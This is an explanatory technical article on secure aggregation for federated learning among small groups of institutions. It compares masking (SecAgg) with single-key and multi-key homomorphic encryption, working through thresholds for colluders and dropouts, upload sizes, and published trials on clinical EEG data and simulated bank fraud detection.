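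For ten institutions, the key directory that is hard to provide for phones can be a list in a contract. NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used framework for federated learning, handles identities in a similar way. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an administrator creates a signed startup kit for each institution, with its certificates and login credentials. Whoever issues the kits can also create fake members, so the operator of the aggregation server should not issue them.

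### What small numbers make worse

A group of ten members with a threshold of seven can withstand three members colluding with a malicious server, or three members dropping out. It can withstand both at once as long as the colluders keep responding.

A group of three cannot tolerate both a colluder and a dropout. A threshold of two allows one member to drop out but no colluders, while a threshold of three allows a colluder but requires every member to stay. Tolerating one of each takes at least four members, with a threshold of three.

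No protocol can protect a member from a group that knows all the other inputs. If three hospitals hold 7, 12 and 5, the first two can subtract their values from the sum, 24, to get the third. They don't need the server's help if they know the sum, which members can generally work out from the old and new models. With only two hospitals, each can work out the other's value alone. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) points out that this leak comes from the sum itself and is outside the scope of secure computation.

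Absences also put privacy at greater risk in a small group. If one institution misses a round and returns for the next, the difference between the two sums contains its update, hidden only by the changes in the other nine. A consortium can avoid this by waiting until everyone is back before it runs a round.

Noise large enough to hide a hospital's whole contribution would ruin the model in a group this small. Hospitals therefore depend more on trusting each other, and they have some reason to. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that the hospitals know each other, can sign agreements before training, and have legal safeguards and shared interests.

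### Adding up encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted values without decrypting them. In the simplest arrangement, all the hospitals share one secret key that the server doesn't have. Each hospital encrypts its update and uploads it, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and the hospitals decrypt the total. If a hospital drops out, the server adds up the remaining updates without a recovery step.

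The server never learns the sum, whereas a SecAgg server always does. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that the server doesn't need the sum, since it only coordinates the training and the clients use the result. Hiding the sum is an advantage when an outside company runs the server. Masking could also hide it if the hospitals added one more mask that they all knew and the server did not.

If a single hospital gives the shared key to the server, the server can read every hospital's updates, so the arrangement is safe only if no hospital colludes with the server.

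Encrypted values are also larger than the originals. Paillier's 1999 scheme, still a common baseline, typically turns a number of up to 2,048 bits into a ciphertext of 4,096 bits. Encrypting each 16-bit value separately would make an update 256 times as large, about 51 gigabytes for the ten hospitals' model.

Packing puts many values into one large number before encryption. In decimal, one hospital could write (7, 2) as 7002, and two others could write (12, 3) as 12003 and (5, 4) as 5004. The three numbers add up to 24009, which gives the sums 24 and 9. The zeros leave room for the sums to grow without overlapping, like the spare bits in a masked value. With 20 bits per slot, one Paillier ciphertext holds 102 values, and the 51 gigabytes shrink to about 500 megabytes.

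Newer systems mostly use the lattice schemes BFV, which adds integers exactly, and CKKS, which works with approximate real numbers. Both rely on the same Ring-LWE assumption as Willow. A ciphertext consists of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so it can hold thousands of values. It is larger than the data because each coefficient needs room for the errors that hide the value, and because a ciphertext usually has two parts. Hospitals that share a key can't share the public random polynomial $a$ from Willow's formula. If two hospitals used the same $a$, subtracting one ciphertext from the other would cancel the key and reveal the difference between their updates.

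Partly filled ciphertexts waste space. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) measured CKKS ciphertexts with 4,096 slots in a study with three clients. A vector of 768 values took up a whole ciphertext of 326 kilobytes, about 106 times its unencrypted size at 32 bits per value. A vector of 120,000 values nearly filled 30 ciphertexts, which took 9.8 megabytes, about 20 times its unencrypted size. With SecAgg and 16-bit inputs, the longer vector would take 270 kilobytes.

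The study proposes sending the short vectors, each summarising one image, instead of gradients, and reports that this cuts the data sent 30-fold. For 1,092 images per client, the total falls from 32.1 gigabytes to 1.07. But the study gets the larger figure by assuming a separate encrypted gradient for every image. In federated averaging, each client sends one update per round however many images it has, so three clients training a 120,000-parameter model would upload only 29 megabytes in total per round.

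Other tests found much smaller overheads. In *FedHENet* (2026), a method that needs just one round of training, encryption made the payload of ten clients 2.25 times larger and added less than 5% to the computing time. The overhead also depends on how the institutions divide the data. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a dissertation in which Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel split about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals. Encryption added about 30% to the computation when each hospital had different patients but the same measurements, which is the usual case for federated averaging. It added about 450% when the hospitals held different information about the same patients, and 1,200% in the most complicated arrangement.

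### A separate key for each hospital

Multi-key schemes remove the danger of a shared secret key. In the usual version, each hospital keeps its own secret key, so nobody holds the full key. The hospitals combine their public keys into one that everybody encrypts with. To decrypt the sum, each hospital applies its secret key to it and sends the result, called a decryption share.

A decryption share would reveal something about the secret key used to compute it, so the hospital adds noise. Recent attacks have shown that this noise must be very large. At a common security setting, it must be about $2^{64}$ times the noise already in the ciphertext, which adds about 64 bits to every coefficient.

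Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid this by having each hospital remember the errors it used for encryption and remove them during decryption. Hospital $i$ has an update $x_i$, a secret key $k_i$ and a random share $r_i$, and all the $r_i$ add up to zero. It sends

$$b_i = -a(k_i + r_i) + e_i + \Delta x_i, \qquad h_i = a k_i - e_i + e'_i,$$

where $\Delta$ is a scaling factor and $e_i$ and $e'_i$ are small random errors. The first message goes to the server and the second to whoever is to learn the sum. Adding the two gives

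$$b_i + h_i = \Delta x_i - a r_i + e'_i.$$

The secret key no longer appears, leaving the update plus a mask, $-a r_i$. The masks cancel in the sum because the $r_i$ are additive secret shares of zero.

For example, let the modulus be 1009, with $a = 523$ and $\Delta = 30$. Three hospitals hold 7, 12 and 5, their shares of zero are 100, 250 and −350, and their final errors are 1, −2 and 2. Their combined messages are 379, 778 and 573, which add up to 1730, or 721 modulo 1009. Dividing 721 by 30 and rounding gives 24, the correct sum.

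The researchers tested this with 16.4 million parameters and settings for 32 clients. Sums of 32 values of 16 bits each need 21 bits, which is exactly the precision of their smallest BFV setting, so the sizes are easy to compare with masking. The older multi-key scheme in the table has one bit less precision:

| Method | Encrypted or masked update | Decryption share | Total upload per client |
|---|---|---|---|
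| No protection | 33 MB | None | 33 MB |
| SecAgg | 43 MB | None | 43 MB |
| New multi-key scheme | 86 MB | 86 MB | 172 MB |
| Older multi-key scheme | 492 MB | 246 MB | 737 MB |

These sizes are calculated from the bits per value in each method and leave out short keys. If one hospital combines the decryption shares to keep the sum from the server, it also has to download 31 of them, or about 2.7 gigabytes.

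Encrypting, adding and decrypting took about 6 seconds of processor time with the new scheme and 38 to 53 seconds with the older one. At the 2017 prototype's speed, a SecAgg client would need about 10 seconds to generate its masks and the server another 10 to remove them, though modern processors are much faster. The computation is practical either way, so masking's clearest advantage is its smaller upload. With 100 million parameters, each of the ten hospitals would upload about 1.05 gigabytes using the new scheme at 42 bits per value, compared with 250 megabytes using masking. On a 100-megabit-per-second line, the uploads would take 84 seconds and 20 seconds, respectively.

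If one hospital is missing, the others can't decrypt the sum. They can set up new shares of zero without it and restart the round, which is quick because setup took each client about 14 milliseconds. In *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025), the hospitals instead split their secret keys with Shamir's scheme at the beginning. Each adds up the shares it holds, and any $k$ of them can then decrypt together. Hospitals that join later can encrypt with the same public key without repeating the setup.

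The choice between these arrangements is again a choice between colluders and dropouts. This is what ten hospitals can tolerate if the server is honest but curious:

| Protection | Members that may collude with the server | Members that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg with a threshold of 7 | 6 | 3 |
| One shared key | 0 | No fixed limit |
| Multi-key, everyone decrypts | 9 | 0 |
| Multi-key, any 7 decrypt | 5 | 3 |

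The nine in the third row is of little use, since nine colluders can find the last hospital's update by subtraction.

The recent quantum attack on structured lattices calls for some caution here, as it does with Willow, because Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use polynomials with degrees from 2,048 to 8,192. Ryan notes that an attack's success depends heavily on the modulus and the size of the errors as well as the degree. Neither Ryan nor CIRG assessed homomorphic encryption, and nobody has published a practical attack on it.

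### Encrypting less, or encrypting differently

An institution can also reduce overhead by encrypting fewer values. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Omar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MASER, a system in which each client marks its most important parameters after training, for example the largest 10%. The server selects parameters by majority vote, and all clients then encrypt only those. Training with MASER took 1.48 to 5 times as long as training without protection, compared with 4.7 to 39 times for ordinary multi-key encryption.

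Most of this saving comes from sending fewer values, so the same approach would also shrink masked uploads. If the ten hospitals agreed on the same tenth of their parameters, each masked upload would fall from 250 to 25 megabytes. The vote also weakens privacy, because it reveals to the server which parameters each client marked, and that choice depends on the client's data.

Hybrid encryption also reduces the upload. The client encrypts its update with an ordinary cipher, which barely increases its size, and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. The server then runs the cipher's decryption homomorphically, which turns the update into a homomorphic ciphertext without revealing it. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), the upload was one-sixteenth the size of the encrypted model that each client then had to download, so most of the traffic was download.

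In some designs, this requires a lot of computation on the server. *Federated Learning* (2025), which combines BFV with a cipher called PASTA, reports uploads more than 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone. But the server needed 1,451 seconds to convert 8,000 parameters from one client. At that rate, converting one hospital's 100 million parameters would take about 210 days. The 2,000-fold reduction also overstates the method's advantage. Ordinary encryption doesn't make data smaller, so the BFV upload must have been at least 2,000 times the size of the update, which suggests very poor packing. Total traffic only halved, because the download stayed as large as before.

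### A trial on clinical EEG data

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* gives one of the few detailed measurements of masking in a hospital setting, although its hospitals were simulated on a single computer. The model had 60,034 parameters and classified recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. The study used SecAgg+-style masking with 32-bit masked values and no added noise.

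With ten clients, the basic version sent about 2.5 megabytes per round in total. Ten unprotected updates at 32 bits per parameter would take 2.4 megabytes, which puts the overhead at 3%. But only eight of the ten clients trained in each run, and compared with eight updates the overhead is 29%. The experiment's records lack the traffic figures for unprotected training needed to tell which comparison is right.

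Rounds took 56% longer with masking, 98 seconds instead of 63. Cryptography accounted for very little of the increase, with logged aggregation taking about 0.09 seconds per round and the clients' own protocol work about 0.01. Most of the delay probably came from passing extra messages between simulated clients on one machine, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what real hospitals would experience.

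The trial also shows that SecAgg+ makes little sense for ten institutions. Compared with ordinary SecAgg, limiting each client to five neighbours saved the whole group 45 kilobytes and about 0.03 seconds of server time per round, but it also lowered the threshold from six to three, so three neighbours colluding with the server could expose a client. The saving was more useful with 70 clients, where the server's time per round fell from 8 seconds to 0.4.

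Another version lets clients check the server's addition, which they can't do in SecAgg. An independent notary publishes a random vector. Each client multiplies it entry by entry with its update, adds the products and sends the notary the total. Suppose three clients hold (7, 2), (12, 3) and (5, 4) and the random vector is (3, 5). Their totals are 31, 51 and 35, which add up to 117. The server announces the sum (24, 9), and the clients confirm that $3 \times 24 + 5 \times 9 = 117$.

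This check catches accidental errors but not a server that cheats carefully. The server knows the random vector before it announces the sum, so it could announce (29, 6), which also gives 117. The actual version uses five random vectors, which a server could get around in the same way. The check roughly doubled the traffic to 4.9 megabytes per round, and the notary learns five numbers about each update.

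The trial shows that masking works with a small medical model and adds little overhead. It does not show how well masking recovers from failures, because no clients dropped out during the tests, or whether masking affects accuracy, because no accuracy figures remain for unprotected training.

### Payment fraud at five simulated banks

The project by Roth and colleagues included researchers from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo. They simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each, and no bank's training data included every type of fraud. Models trained at one bank scored 0.643 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed fraud and false alarms. The federated model scored 0.903, close to the 0.925 scored by a model trained on all the data together.

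The protection was differential privacy rather than secure aggregation. Each bank clipped the gradient of every transaction and added noise during its own training. After 100 rounds, this is how the model did:

| Privacy budget ($\varepsilon$) | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.920 |
| 50 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.879 |
| 1 | 0.791 |

With $\varepsilon = 10$, one transaction can make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak even though the model still works well. A meaningful guarantee, at $\varepsilon = 1$, lowered the score by 0.129. Roth and colleagues note that even a drop of 0.04 has a measurable effect at high transaction volumes.

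This noise protects single transactions, but the server still sees each bank's update and may learn which kinds of fraud that bank suffers from. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates with very little extra communication. With about 50 inputs, the model would have around 6,000 parameters, and SecAgg would add roughly 3 kilobytes to each bank's 12-kilobyte update.

Roth and colleagues assume that every bank behaves honestly, and propose adding secure aggregation later to address this. Secure aggregation would not be enough on its own, because the banks would also need to prove the size of their inputs, as in ACORN.

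### A benchmark that SecAgg should have passed

Panth and Nigam (2026) judge SecAgg much less favourably in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*. They compare it with their own protocol, DSFL, which divides the banks into small groups and uses pairwise masks only within each group. For 1,000 banks, they give 85.2 seconds for SecAgg, 12.4 for DSFL and 420.5 for Paillier encryption.

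They measured only ten simulated banks, on one machine, and extrapolated the other times from how fast they expected each method's running time to grow. For SecAgg, they assumed that time grows with the square of the number of banks, so 1,000 banks take 10,000 times as long as ten. The total number of key exchanges does grow that fast, but the banks carry them out in parallel. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 28 seconds for a full run with 1,000 clients, including network delays.

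Extrapolated back to the ten banks at the same growth rates, SecAgg's time would have been about 9 milliseconds and DSFL's between 31 and 124, depending on whether DSFL's groups grow from five banks to the recommended 20. Under the benchmark's own assumptions, SecAgg is therefore faster for a consortium of realistic size.

In the benchmark, SecAgg also fails completely when 20% of the banks drop out, because their masks no longer cancel. This happens in Protocol 0, the bare masking scheme, but not in full SecAgg. With ten banks and a threshold of seven, losing two would leave eight, one more than needed, and the server would get the exact sum of their updates. Panth and Nigam's comparison table lists "heavy recovery" for SecAgg, which contradicts the failure in their test.

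DSFL has no self-mask, so if a bank's update arrives after the other banks in its group have revealed the seeds they shared with that bank, the server can read the update. The privacy proof covers only banks that stay to the end of the round.

Another problem is that the formula assigns banks to groups at random and doesn't ensure equal sizes. Unless the software corrects for this, splitting ten banks into two groups would leave one bank alone, with nobody to share a mask with, in about 2% of rounds.

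DSFL also requires each bank to send an integrity tag, which the bank computes from its masked update and a random vector chosen by the server. The server has both inputs, so it could compute the tag itself. A dishonest bank can send a false update with a matching tag, and Panth and Nigam acknowledge that the tags don't detect harmful updates of this kind.
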